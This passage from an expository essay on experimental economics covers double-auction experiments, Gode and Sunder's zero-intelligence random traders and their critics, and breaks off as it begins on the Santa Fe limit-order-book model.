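They then ran new experiments in which they told traders, before trading began, that a trade in a similar market had taken place at a certain price. They chose this price at random so that the starting point would not depend on the traders' bargaining. Excess rent predicted the price changes better than excess supply did, both in double auctions and in markets where people haggled as Chamberlin's students had. These results support Smith's account of how prices move. But as the researchers acknowledge, neither his account nor the excess-supply account has a rigorous basis in individual behaviour, so a good fit does not show how the traders chose their bids and asks.

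### Larger samples

Ten classroom experiments are a small sample, but many people have repeated them since. Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues ran 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 people for *Competitive Market Behavior* (2023). Prices converged after a few periods. They typically started too low, as in test 1, and the records of more than 80,000 bids and asks suggest this was partly because buyers initially bargained more aggressively than sellers.

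Results are further from the predicted outcome when ordinary teachers run the market. On MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments, students in countries including the United States, China and Spain have traded in about 9,000 double-auction periods. Most classes played only one or two periods, and most students earned no money from their choices. Average efficiency was 81.5%, and α averaged about 28, more than twice its value in the first period of test 1. Students made about 10% fewer trades than predicted. Slightly less than half of the lost surplus came from trades involving extramarginal traders, and the rest from profitable trades that nobody made.

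Even so, prices moved in the predicted direction within a period. The first trade was on average 15.3% above the predicted price, and the last only 1.7%. Since prices started too high in these markets and too low in those of Ikica and colleagues, the double auction does not seem to favour the same side in every setting.

### Markets at trading conventions

John List studied the question outside the classroom in *Testing Neoclassical Competitive Theory in Multilateral Decentralized Markets*, using people who already traded sports cards and collector pins. At a sports card convention, he recruited dealers as sellers and visitors as buyers. The dealers stayed at their tables, and the buyers walked around and bargained with them. List assigned the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, as in a laboratory, and each group of 12 buyers and 12 sellers traded for five periods.

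*Testing the Hayek hypothesis* (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022) collects the results. In the first design, theory predicted 7 trades at a price between $13 and $14. The average number of trades was between 7 and 8 in every period, and efficiency rose from 89% in the first period to 95% in the fifth. In another design, all sellers had the same cost of $13.50, much as in Smith's test 4. At first the average price was $15.90 and efficiency was 73%. By the fifth period the price had fallen to $13.70 and efficiency was 96%.

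These results help to separate the effects of Smith's two changes to Chamberlin's market, public offers and repeated periods. List's traders haggled at tables, sometimes within earshot of others, instead of calling out offers to the whole room. They still came close to the predicted outcome, so a formal double auction was not necessary. List kept the repeated periods, which suggests that repetition accounts for part of the difference between Smith's results and Chamberlin's.

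Practice seems to have mattered more for children. In markets with 24 children under 13, efficiency was 43% in the first period and 40% in the second, then rose to 95% by the fifth. In smaller markets, efficiency in the fifth period was 97% among children who already traded often and 71% among those who rarely traded. List ran only two sessions of each smaller market, so the gap between these groups is uncertain. Experience did not always help adults. In a later set of markets, efficiency was lowest when both buyers and sellers were experienced, although List ran only one session of each combination.

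### How much rationality did the traders need?

Smith's markets tended to approach equilibrium even though they had a few dozen traders at most and each trader knew only the number on their own card. Smith later called the claim that such markets can realise the gains from trade the *Hayek hypothesis*, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices coordinate knowledge no single person has. The classroom and convention results support the hypothesis by showing that competitive outcomes do not require a huge number of traders, public knowledge of everyone's values, or an auctioneer.

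Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a theorem that explains how so few people could be enough. If at least two buyers and two sellers trade, and each makes the best possible offer given everyone else's, the result is a competitive equilibrium. But this assumes that people choose as if they knew one another's values. The theorem gives another set of sufficient conditions, but it doesn't show whether Smith's students met them or needed to.

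List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tested more directly whether the individuals had to be rational. At a shopping mall, they asked young people aged 6 to 18 to choose among combinations of juice and crisps from 11 different menus, and checked the choices against GARP, the test of consistency used on Hammond and Traub's students. About 55% violated it at least once. List and Millimet then set up haggling markets in which all the buyers were children who had failed the test. After a few rounds, these markets became efficient and prices followed the theory. The buyers' inconsistency did give sellers more of the surplus than they received in markets of experienced, consistent children.

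The same study suggests that markets can also make people more consistent. List and Millimet gave some of the young people sports cards worth about $25, which drew most of them into trading. Seven months after the first test, those who had traded committed about two fewer violations on average, while the number hardly changed among those who got no cards and did not trade. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, finding rational traders in an efficient market does not show that their rationality made the market efficient, because trading may have made them rational.

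Children who fail a test with juice and crisps are also irrational only in a limited way. They may choose snacks inconsistently and still see that paying $10 for something worth $15 is a good deal. Everyone in these experiments could try to make a profit, remember earlier prices and adjust their offers. Smith thought learning was essential, but all his traders could learn, so he could not test whether a market would work without it.

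The MobLab data contain a hint that it might. When the price rose at one trade, it tended to fall at the next. The correlation between successive price changes was −0.46, close to the −0.5 expected if every price were an independent random draw.

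## Gode and Sunder's random bidders

Around 1990, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder at Carnegie Mellon University filled a market with traders who were unable to learn. This let them test what Smith could not, although they had set out to study something else.

### A course on program trading

After the stock market crashed in 1987, the press and most investigators blamed computer programs that traded automatically. Sunder doubted this, reasoning that if the programs imitated human traders, they should produce similar results, only faster. To learn more, he designed a course in which students first traded by hand in a computerised double auction and then wrote programs to trade for them.

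In one of these markets in 1989, six students were buyers and six were sellers. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Twelve programs written by students then traded with the same values and costs. The programs had little in common with one another or with how their authors traded by hand. The programs' prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and soon settled between $82 and $86. But they fluctuated more than the students' prices, and the programs made many more bids and asks for each trade.

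The students found it hard to write trading strategies and asked their teachers for a program to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote a strategy in one line of code and filled a market with twelve copies of it. Prices varied more than in the other two markets but still came close to the predicted range. The copies realised about 99% of the possible surplus, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder were convinced their software had a bug. They searched for months and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

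### The algorithm

Gode and Sunder called their programs zero-intelligence traders and defined two kinds. Prices could go up to 200.

- A constrained (ZI-C) buyer bids a random number between 0 and the value of the unit, with every number equally likely.
- A constrained (ZI-C) seller asks a random number between the cost of the unit and 200.
- An unconstrained (ZI-U) buyer or seller picks a random number from the whole range, ignoring value and cost.

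Neither kind of trader remembers past prices or tries to make a larger profit. A ZI-C buyer with a value of 100 is as likely to bid 95 as 5, even if another buyer has just paid 10.

In the market Ladley describes, the computer chose traders at random to name a price. Buyers could improve on the current bid and sellers on the current ask. Each trade took place at the bid or the ask, whichever came first, and cancelled all other bids and asks. Traders could have several units but had to trade them in order, with buyers starting with their most valuable unit and sellers with their cheapest.

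In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared ZI-U programs, ZI-C programs and business students in five markets. Each market had twelve traders and its own set of values and costs. The students had four minutes to trade, and the programs had 30 seconds.

Comparing the two kinds of program shows the effect of the no-loss constraint, and comparing ZI-C programs with students shows the effect of everything else that people bring to a market, including motivation, memory and skill. Smith had thought that some of this was essential. According to *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023), his conditions for an effective experimental market included rewards for performance, a no-loss rule and binding contracts. The ZI-C markets kept the no-loss rule and binding contracts, but rewards could not affect programs that bid at random.

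### Efficiency in the five markets

Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reprint the average efficiencies, in percent:

| Market | ZI-U programs | ZI-C programs | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The no-loss constraint raised efficiency by 9 to 49 percentage points. In the first four markets, the students' efficiency was within one point of the ZI-C programs', and in the fifth it was about seven points lower.

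The ZI-U results depend mostly on the values and costs in each market. Unconstrained traders will accept any price, so with enough time they trade every unit they can, including those that cost more than they are worth. In the market with eight traders, all four pairs would trade and efficiency would be 40%, regardless of who traded with whom. One would expect the 48.8% efficiency in market 4 if many of its extramarginal units were very wasteful to trade.

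The design also helped the ZI-C traders. Each had to trade its best units first, so few extramarginal units were available early in a period, when they could have displaced better ones. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) simulated the same units spread among more traders, with one unit each, and efficiency fell. The ZI-C figures therefore depend partly on how the experimenters distributed the units.

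Students and ZI-C programs differed more in their prices than in their efficiency. The students' prices settled near equilibrium after some initial adjustment, while the programs' prices fluctuated more and did not get closer to equilibrium over time. The students' individual profits also moved slightly closer to their equilibrium levels in later periods, but the programs' did not. Learning therefore seems to have affected prices and the division of the surplus, but it was not necessary for high efficiency in these markets.

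### Why prices drift towards equilibrium

Although ZI-C traders did not learn, their prices tended to approach equilibrium within each period. Tubaro (2009) notes in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* that the typical distance from the equilibrium price fell significantly as more trades took place.

This happens because buyers with high values choose their bids from a wider range, so their bids are higher on average. In the market with eight traders, the buyer at 10 would outbid the buyer at 6 in 70% of random pairs of bids, and the buyer at 4 in 80%. Sellers with low costs likewise tend to ask for less. Since the double auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask, these buyers and sellers tend to trade first and leave the market.

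Each time they do, the range of possible prices narrows. The first trade in the small market could be at any price from 3 to 10. If it is between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3, the highest remaining value is 8 and the lowest remaining cost is 5, so the next price must be between 5 and 8. If the buyer at 8 and the seller at 5 then trade, the highest remaining value is 6 and the lowest remaining cost is 7, so trading stops. As Tubaro points out, units don't always trade in this order, but price priority makes large departures from this order less likely.

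This process depends on the no-loss constraint. Without it, all buyers bid from the same range, so those with high values have no advantage, and the range of prices doesn't narrow as traders leave.

The drift also starts again in every period, when all the traders return with the same values and costs. But in Smith's first test, prices came closer to the prediction over the five periods. Random bidders cannot reproduce that improvement because they carry nothing over from one period to the next.

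### How each rule limits the loss of surplus

When Gode and Sunder presented their results at a conference in Arizona, others suggested that the high efficiency might depend on the particular values and costs they had used. In their 1997 paper, Gode and Sunder examined which market rules limit losing trades, missed trades and displacement.

The no-loss constraint rules out losing trades, and repeated bidding prevents most missed trades. Suppose a buyer with a value of 1 meets a seller with a cost of 0, and each names one random price between 0 and 1. The bid exceeds the ask only half the time, so expected efficiency is 50%. Sunder gives the same figure for an auction that ends after one round, and reports that further rounds raise the lower bound on efficiency to 81%. The remaining loss comes from displacement.

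To see how market rules limit displacement, suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and *n* others value it at *b*, between 0 and 1. If the seller gives the unit to a random buyer, the probability of displacement is *n*/(*n* + 1). When *n* is very large, expected efficiency is close to *b*, which can be almost zero.

Now suppose the seller holds a *sealed-bid auction*, in which each buyer privately submits one bid and the highest bidder must buy at that price. The highest of very many random bids between 0 and *b* will be almost exactly *b*. The buyer at 1 therefore wins only by bidding above *b*, which has a probability of 1 − *b* and yields a surplus of 1. Otherwise a low-value buyer wins, with probability *b*, and the surplus is only *b*. Expected efficiency is

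(1 − *b*) · 1 + *b* · *b* = 1 − *b* + *b*².

The slope of this expression is −1 + 2*b*, so its minimum is at *b* = 1/2. Average efficiency there is 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so it cannot fall below 75%.

Efficiency has a lower bound because displacement becomes less likely as it becomes more wasteful. If *b* is 0.1, displacement wastes 0.9 of the surplus but happens only one time in ten. If *b* is 0.9, it happens nine times in ten but wastes only 0.1. Expected efficiency is 91% in both cases. The trade-off arises because the highest bid wins and nobody bids above their own value, not because buyers weigh the profit from a bid against its chance of winning.

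The lower bound on expected efficiency is higher when there are fewer low-value buyers. With *n* of them, the probability of displacement is *b* · *n*/(*n* + 1), which is *b* times the probability if the seller chose a buyer at random. With only one, expected efficiency is at least 87.5%.

Sunder reports that the lower bound rises from 75% to 81% when sellers also quote prices and the market collects all bids and asks before matching them. A low-value buyer then has to outbid the high-value buyer and also bid more than the seller's ask.

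Efficiency also depends on when the market matches bids with asks. If the seller in the example sold to the first bidder instead of waiting for the highest bid, the probability of displacement would return to *n*/(*n* + 1), as if there were no auction. For the same reason, a continuous double auction is less efficient than one that collects offers before matching them, although it finds prices faster. Efficiency improves when traders can see the current offers, because those who should trade at equilibrium can outbid or undercut the others sooner.

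These bounds are averages for random bidders. A single sale can still go to the wrong buyer, and people who hold out for a better price may miss trades that random bidders would eventually make.

### Price ceilings above equilibrium

In theory, a ban on prices above 47 should have no effect if the equilibrium price is 46.5. But in 1981, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott, and separately Smith and Arlington Williams, found in experiments that such *non-binding* price ceilings did affect people's trading before prices settled. The researchers suspected that the ceiling changed how people bargained by forcing sellers to open with lower asks, which might lead buyers to bid less.

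In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder repeated the Smith and Williams experiment with ZI-C traders who ignored the ceiling. When the market rejected bids and asks above 47, the average price fell from 46.5 to 45.01.

For example, in a market with one buyer whose value is 1 and one seller whose cost is 0, random prices average 0.5. A price ceiling of 0.8 rules out higher prices, so the average falls to 0.4 even though neither trader has changed strategy.

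The random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that experimenters had found with people. Prices clustered below the ceiling, rose during each period and varied less in later trades. Efficiency hardly changed, but some profit moved from sellers to buyers. The random traders could not reproduce the other two effects. Differences in bargaining ability between human buyers and sellers persisted under a ceiling, but the random traders all bargained alike. Prices in the human markets also rose temporarily above the old ceiling after the experimenters removed it, which Gode and Sunder attribute to memory. Smith also used traders' memory of earlier prices to explain the overshoot in his markets with rising demand.

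Once prices in a human market had settled, a new price ceiling had no effect. Gode and Sunder concluded that people who know the market can adjust their behaviour enough to offset the rule, while people who are still learning cannot. Other evidence suggests that random bidders behave most like beginners. Ladley reports that in 1996 Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman compared three models of double auctions with students' trading. The random-bidder model explained the order of trades and the results of inexperienced groups well, but none of the three adequately explained how prices formed.

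The effect of a ceiling on efficiency can depend on a small detail of how the market enforces it. Gode and Sunder simulated a market where one seller had a cost of 0 and two buyers had values of 1 and 0.4. Without a ceiling, efficiency averaged about 91%. They then set a ceiling of 0.4, at the bottom of the equilibrium range, and rejected all higher bids. This excluded 60% of the high-value buyer's bids and none of the low-value buyer's. The low-value buyer therefore made 2.5 times as many valid bids and should win about five times in seven, for an expected efficiency of

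(2/7) · 100% + (5/7) · 40% ≈ 57%.

Efficiency in the simulations was about 55.5%. When the market instead lowered excessive bids to the ceiling of 0.4 and accepted them, efficiency stayed at about 91%. The traders, their values and the ceiling were the same in both versions, so the rule for handling high bids caused the entire difference.

### Two goods, linked markets and biased traders

The traders so far exchanged one good for money, which made it easy to define a loss. Gode, Stephen Spear and Sunder extended the model to traders who start with two goods and exchange one for the other. Ladley reports that these random traders reached *Pareto-efficient* outcomes, from which no further exchange could make one trader better off without making another worse off. These outcomes were also close to the competitive equilibrium.

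If people accept only exchanges that make them better off, they can keep trading until no such exchange is left. Nobody has to search for the best exchange, because random proposals will eventually include the remaining ones. But traders must be able to tell which of two combinations of goods they prefer. This supports Tubaro's view that ZI-C traders have more than zero intelligence, because they must recognise when an exchange would make them better off.

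Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder studied random traders in several linked markets. Sunder reports that the single-market results carry over, but that efficiency declines if there are inventories between markets. He attributes the decline to weaker market discipline.

Jamal and Sunder (1996), in *Bayesian Equilibrium in Double Auctions Populated by Biased Heuristic Traders*, simulated markets for assets of uncertain value to test whether traders had to interpret imperfect information about that value correctly. The correct method is *Bayes' rule*, which specifies how much to change an estimate in response to new evidence. One group of traders used Bayes' rule, a second used an approximation of it based on experience, and a third used two rules of thumb that psychologists have found to be biased. The first rule, *representativeness*, is judging how likely something is by how closely the evidence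 resembles it. The second, *anchoring and adjustment*, is starting from an old estimate and moving part of the way towards the new evidence.

All three groups reached the same *Bayesian equilibrium*, the outcome predicted for profit-maximising traders who use Bayes' rule, although the second and third took longer. Sunder and Jamal explain in *Why do Biased Heuristics Approximate Bayes Rule in Double Auctions?* that the heuristics only set the limits within which traders bid at random, and that using them repeatedly approximates Bayes' rule.

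Repetition can correct a bias. If a trader's estimate starts at 0, the evidence repeatedly points to 100, and the trader moves a fifth of the way towards it each time, the estimate is only 20 after one adjustment but about 89 after ten. Such traders have to remember their latest estimate. The result therefore shows that a market can work without correct reasoning about probabilities, but not that it can work without learning.

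### What Gode and Sunder concluded

In 1993, Gode and Sunder wrote that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". In a passage that Tubaro quotes, they said that human motives and abilities had an effect of "a second-order magnitude at best". They also suggested that Adam Smith's invisible hand could produce "aggregate rationality not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

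The efficiency figures support these claims for the five markets Gode and Sunder tested, but the evidence on prices is weaker because only the students' prices became steady. Sunder later wrote more cautiously, describing random choice within the no-loss constraint as an extremely weak pursuit of self-interest and arguing that this may be enough to make a market efficient. If the constraint is part of the traders' behaviour instead of a market rule, then their behaviour is partly responsible for the efficiency.

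Gode and Sunder intended random bidding as a benchmark, not a realistic description of people. *Double Auction Dynamics* places human behaviour somewhere between two benchmarks, random bidding and traders who respond fully to the rules. Sunder suggests using random bidders to explain early trading and standard equilibrium theory to explain where prices end up. In the fifth of the original markets, however, the students fell outside the benchmarks because they realised less of the surplus than the random programs did.

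## Markets in which random bidders fail

Gode and Sunder argued that the rules of the double auction explain both its high efficiency and the movement of its prices towards equilibrium. The total surplus from a trade doesn't depend on its price, so either claim could be true without the other. Critics have since found markets where random bidders realise all the surplus at prices away from equilibrium, and others where they lose half of it.

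### Full efficiency at the wrong price

Suppose eight sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each value one unit at 150. At any price above 50, all eight sellers want to sell but only five can, so those left out have reason to ask for less. The equilibrium price is therefore 50.

If the traders are ZI-C programs and prices can go up to 200, buyers bid between 0 and 150 and sellers ask between 50 and 200. A random bid and a random ask can produce a trade only if the bid is at least as high as the ask, so both must be between 50 and 150. In such pairs, the ask averages about 83 and the bid about 117. If the price is equally often the bid or the ask, it averages 100, twice the equilibrium price. Competition between the eight sellers to post the lowest ask would reduce this average somewhat, but not to 50, because no seller asks for less than 50 and nearly all ask for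 more.

Even so, the market loses no surplus. Every trade yields a surplus of 100, regardless of who trades or at what price, and with enough time all five buyers will trade. Even ZI-U programs would be fully efficient, because a buyer who paid 180 would lose 30 but the seller would gain 130.

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random bidders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the error can be predicted from the probabilities alone. It concluded that Gode and Sunder's price result was an artefact of the markets they had chosen. In the example, if there were eight buyers instead of five, any price from 50 to 150 would be an equilibrium, and the random average of 100 would be in the middle. Removing three buyers lowers the equilibrium price to 50, but the remaining traders still draw their bids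 and asks from the same ranges.

People can do better in this kind of market. In Smith's test 4, where all the sellers also had the same cost, prices reached equilibrium once he added payments and a commission.

### Traders that learn from prices

Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly more capable program, the *zero-intelligence-plus* (ZIP) trader, which adjusts its profit margin in response to the market. A ZIP seller with cost *c* and margin *m* asks for *c*(1 + *m*), so a seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 100% asks for 100. If other traders agree on a higher price, the seller raises its margin. If it still has a unit to sell and others are trading at 80, it lowers its margin. If each adjustment moves its ask 30% of the way towards 80, the ask falls from 100 to 94 and then to about 90. In the market with too many sellers, those without a buyer keep undercutting one another, which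 pushes the price towards 50.

Cliff and Bruten found that groups of ZIP traders in markets like Smith's came significantly closer to the results of human groups than ZI-C traders did. ZIP traders do this without calculating which price would earn them the most.

In 1998, Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut designed a trader that does try to find the most profitable price, using simple statistics. A seller uses past bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each possible ask. It then chooses the ask with the highest expected surplus, which is the profit multiplied by the chance of acceptance. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 estimates a 90% chance of selling at 60, a 50% chance at 80 and a 10% chance at 100. The expected surpluses are 9, 15 and 5, so it asks for 80. If competitors start selling for less and the chance at 80 falls to 15%, the expected surplus at 80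 drops to 4.5, and the seller asks for 60 instead. Buyers choose their bids in the same way.

Gjerstad and Shachat compared a later version of this belief-based trader with ZI-C traders and people. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for ZI-C traders, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for belief-based traders. The figure for people covers only periods 6 to 15, after they had had time to learn, whereas the figure for belief-based traders includes the early periods.

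Gode and Sunder based their claim of convergence on the drift of prices towards equilibrium within each period. Gjerstad and Shachat consider this too weak a standard. They imagine a wheat exchange where successive buyers pay $624, $371 and $736, the last buyer of the day pays a price close to equilibrium, and much the same happens the next day. Few people would say that the price of wheat had converged.

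### A market where supply and demand never run out

Random bidders' prices move towards equilibrium within a period because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first and leave. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999) designed a market without this mechanism to see whether human traders' prices would still converge.

Each of their three experiments had 16 students from the California Institute of Technology, who saw their values or costs on a computer screen. When a buyer used a value, or left it unused for two minutes, the computer immediately passed it to another buyer. It did the same with sellers' costs. Trading therefore never changed the values and costs in the market or narrowed the range of possible prices. The students did not know about this recycling. They traded continuously for two to three hours and earned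 money in proportion to their profits.

In the first part of the first experiment, the equilibrium price was between 55 and 60. The researchers also simulated about 1.56 million trades between ZI-C programs with the same values and costs.

| Trades | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first 100 trades | 81.2 | 9.2 |
| Students, last 93 trades | 63.4 | 2.5 |
| ZI-C programs, all trades | 78.3 | 26.0 |

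The students' prices became much steadier and moved most of the way to equilibrium, while the programs' prices were as scattered at the end as at the beginning. When the researchers ran the programs in an ordinary market with the same numbers, the standard deviation of prices was about 23 for all trades but only 12 for the last trade of each period. The programs' prices therefore converged there only because units left the market, so the students must have had another way to find a steady price. Brewer and colleagues do not identify what it was, but memory is an obvious candidate, since a buyer who has just seen several units sell for 63 has little reason to pay 90.

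The students' prices did not always settle near the equilibrium calculated from the values and costs available at any one moment. In the second experiment, this equilibrium was again between 55 and 60, but the buyers' six highest values ranged from 75 to 200 instead of from 65 to 140. The average price in the last 66 trades before the researchers changed the values was 75.9. Brewer and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each value returned to the market. A buyer with a value of 200 tends to trade quickly, so the computer soon gives that value to someone else, while a value of 50 may go unused until it expires. Counting each value and cost every time it appears gives a higher equilibrium price.

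The ZI-C programs' average prices were also fairly close to this adjusted equilibrium, at 78 and 95 in the two settings against equilibria of 80 and 90. This suggests that supply and demand can roughly determine the average price even when traders don't learn. But the researchers could calculate the adjustment only afterwards, from the trades. Each trade uses one value and one cost, so the adjusted supply and demand curves tend to cross near the actual trading prices, and the good fit is partly a result of the method.

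### Letting traders try again

Random bidders can also lose much of the surplus if they get fewer chances to name a price. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all other bids and asks, a rule they described as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the market's high efficiency depended on this rule. A buyer who values the good at 10 but bids 1 is unlikely to find a seller. If another trade cancels that bid, the buyer draws a new one, which will probably be higher.

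LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets with 200 ZI-C traders, each with one unit to trade and a random value or cost. In one version, every trade cancelled the outstanding offers, and the traders who had made them could draw new prices. In the other, offers stayed in place and each trader named only one price. In a 2008 working paper on the same simulations, they also measured how each version lost surplus. The figures are averages over 500 runs, as shares of the largest possible surplus.

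| | Offers cancelled after each trade | Offers left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus realised | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| Lost because traders missed profitable trades | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Lost because extramarginal traders took part | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Even the worst run with cancellation, at 75.9%, was more efficient than the best run without it, at 68.4%. One advantage of leaving offers in place was that good bids and asks remained available, which made it harder for extramarginal traders to get a deal.

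The no-loss constraint is therefore not enough to make a double auction efficient. However, a single price per session is a severe limit, and people in most markets can change an offer that attracts no one. LiCalzi and colleagues found that efficiency could stay high even when a trade cancelled the outstanding offers only some of the time.

The cancellation rule also affects how much learning improves efficiency. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* compares random bidders with traders that learn. Learning raised efficiency sharply when offers stayed in place after a trade, but reduced it slightly when each trade cancelled them. Gode and Sunder tested the importance of learning in markets that cancelled offers after each trade, so learning had little room to raise efficiency.

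### Where the no-loss constraint belongs

Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss constraint as part of the market, reasoning that traders who made losses could not settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to sellers, because someone who already has the good can deliver it at any price, however low.

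For buyers, the argument confuses a limit on cash with a limit at the good's value to the buyer. An exchange can enforce a cash limit. Gjerstad and Shachat note that to enforce a limit at the buyer's value, it would have to ask buyers their values, search them for extra money and confiscate any it found. Even then the limit would be unenforceable, because buyers could lie about their values.

A cash limit is even less useful when a buyer wants several units. If she values one unit at 10 and a second at 6, she may need up to 16 in cash to buy both. But she could then also bid all 16 for the first unit and lose 6.

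Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is a form of individual rationality, and that this rationality is necessary and sufficient for an efficient outcome. They regard Gode and Sunder's result as a special case of a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter. According to the theorem, people who keep proposing random exchanges, but never one that would leave them worse off, eventually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome under fairly weak conditions.

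Gjerstad and Shachat are right that an ordinary exchange could not enforce the constraint against trading at a loss, but "necessary and sufficient" is too strong. The constraint is not necessary in the market with five identical buyers and eight identical sellers, where even traders who accept losses realise all the surplus. It is not sufficient when offers stay in place, because traders who refuse losses then realise only about half. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves note that a double auction can also fall short of the theorem because the ban on resale makes displacement permanent, and because trading one unit at a time can block a deal that would benefit both sides.

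For example, someone with two matching chairs might sell the pair for 110 but want at least 80 for one, because the other would be worth little by itself. A buyer who would pay 70 for one chair or 130 for both could agree with the seller on a price for the pair. But in a market that sells chairs one at a time, they would never trade, however long they made random offers.

Sunder's position is closer to his critics' than the dispute suggests. He likens the no-loss constraint to a budget limit, but in his 2023 chapter he also calls it a condition of individual rationality and writes that his analysis assumes traders have "the judgment to avoid losses". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much credit this judgement deserves for the market outcome.

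Tubaro compares ZI-C traders to the buyers described by Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French engineer, who never pay more for something than it is worth to them but are content with any gain, not just the largest. She therefore agrees that the constraint belongs to the traders, but describes them as improving their position rather than maximising anything. She objects that Gjerstad and Shachat derive the traders' values from maximisation in their formal argument, and so assume the behaviour whose importance is in question.

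She also finds some rationality in the rule that traders with several units must trade their best ones first. In one of Dupuit's examples, a person values water for essential personal needs at 50 francs per hectolitre, water for scrubbing the house at 20 and water for a fountain at 1. When water becomes more expensive, the person gives up the fountain first. Giving up the essential water first would be irrational, and the trading order prevents ZI-C traders from making the equivalent mistake.

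Both abilities take little effort in a laboratory, where people can read their values from a card. Elsewhere, they have to work out what a good is worth to them, and that value may change. A failed coffee harvest, for instance, can make people willing to pay more for tea. As Tubaro points out, a program that draws prices from a fixed range cannot adjust in this way.

### Who earns the surplus

In the market with five buyers and eight sellers, the maximum surplus is 500, and at the equilibrium price of 50 the buyers would receive all of it. If random bidders trade at an average price of 100, the sellers receive half of it. Each buyer is then 50 worse off on average than economic theory predicts, although the market is perfectly efficient.

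LiCalzi and colleagues measured both efficiency and *traders' protection*, which is how well a market helps traders earn the profit they would make at the equilibrium price. Several rules for cancelling offers were about equally efficient, but a rule based on a band of prices around the best bid and ask gave traders more protection.

A cleverer trader might also profit from random bidders. Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, tested how much such a trader could gain. They simulated 16 traders and a *market maker*, a dealer who regularly offers both to buy and to sell. The traders exchanged a security whose underlying value changed over time, and each also placed a private value on holding more or less of it.

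Wright and Wellman's random traders were more capable than Gode and Sunder's. Each estimated the security's final value and then demanded a random profit from a set range. The traders came in ten versions with different settings, and most versions would also accept an existing offer that gave them at least half the profit they wanted. Wright and Wellman looked for combinations in which no trader could earn noticeably more by switching versions. They then replaced one trader with a program that learned by trial and error which version to use in which market conditions.

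In one of these markets, the learning program earned 468.1 on average, about 1.4% more than the random traders' 461.8. It found a profitable strategy in all 20 markets the researchers tested. The program's average gain rose from 4.7 to 10.9 when the other traders could no longer accept an existing offer that gave them only half the profit they wanted.

These gains are small partly because Wright and Wellman had already chosen good settings for the random traders. Switching to some of the worse settings lowered a trader's earnings by more than learning raised them. The learning program also chose only among the same ten versions, so a more flexible one might earn more.

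### How much the traders contribute

Gode and Sunder played down the traders' abilities, but their efficiency figures can also support the opposite conclusion. In all five of their markets, adding the no-loss constraint changed efficiency more than replacing ZI-C programs with students did. If refusing a loss is a market rule, the students' other abilities mattered little. In most ordinary markets, though, it must be something traders do, and on that reading the traders' behaviour had the largest effect in the experiment.

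Under Gode and Sunder's rules, traders who refuse losses and keep naming new prices can realise nearly all the surplus without memory, learning or any attempt to find the best price. This narrower claim about efficiency is still surprising. The claim about prices holds up less well. Random bidders can produce the right average price in symmetric markets and some convergence within a period, but the markets with steady prices had traders who responded to earlier bids, asks and trades. ZIP and belief-based traders show that this response can be quite simple.

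## The London Stock Exchange modelled with random orders

Gode and Sunder could calculate the equilibrium price and the surplus for their random bidders, but nobody can do this on a stock exchange, where traders' values are private. Electronic exchanges do record every order, though. In the early 2000s, a group around the physicist Doyne Farmer at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico used such records to test whether random orders could account for either the gap between buying and selling prices or price volatility.

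### Resting orders and market orders

Most modern exchanges run a continuous double auction with a *limit order book*. A trader who can wait submits a *limit order*, giving the number of shares and the worst price they will accept. If nobody on the other side will trade at that price, the order stays in the book until someone does or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry submits a *market order*, which trades immediately at the best prices in the book.

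*Statistical theory of the continuous double auction*, by Eric Smith, Farmer and colleagues, gives the example of an order book where the cheapest 200 shares are on sale at $60 and the next 300 at $60.25. A market order for 250 shares buys all 200 at $60 and 50 at $60.25. The lowest selling price, or *best ask*, is now $60.25. Suppose the *best bid*, the highest price in any resting order to buy, is $59.90. The market order has then widened the *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the two, from 10 cents to 35. If someone now offers shares at $60.10, the spread narrows to 20 cents.

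The spread is the cost of trading immediately instead of waiting, because anyone who buys and then sells at once loses it. Market orders and cancellations tend to widen it, and new limit orders narrow it.

### A market where nobody decides anything

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a model in which all three kinds of event happen at random. Researchers often call it the Santa Fe model. It has four important quantities:

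| Symbol | Meaning | Units |
|---|---|---|
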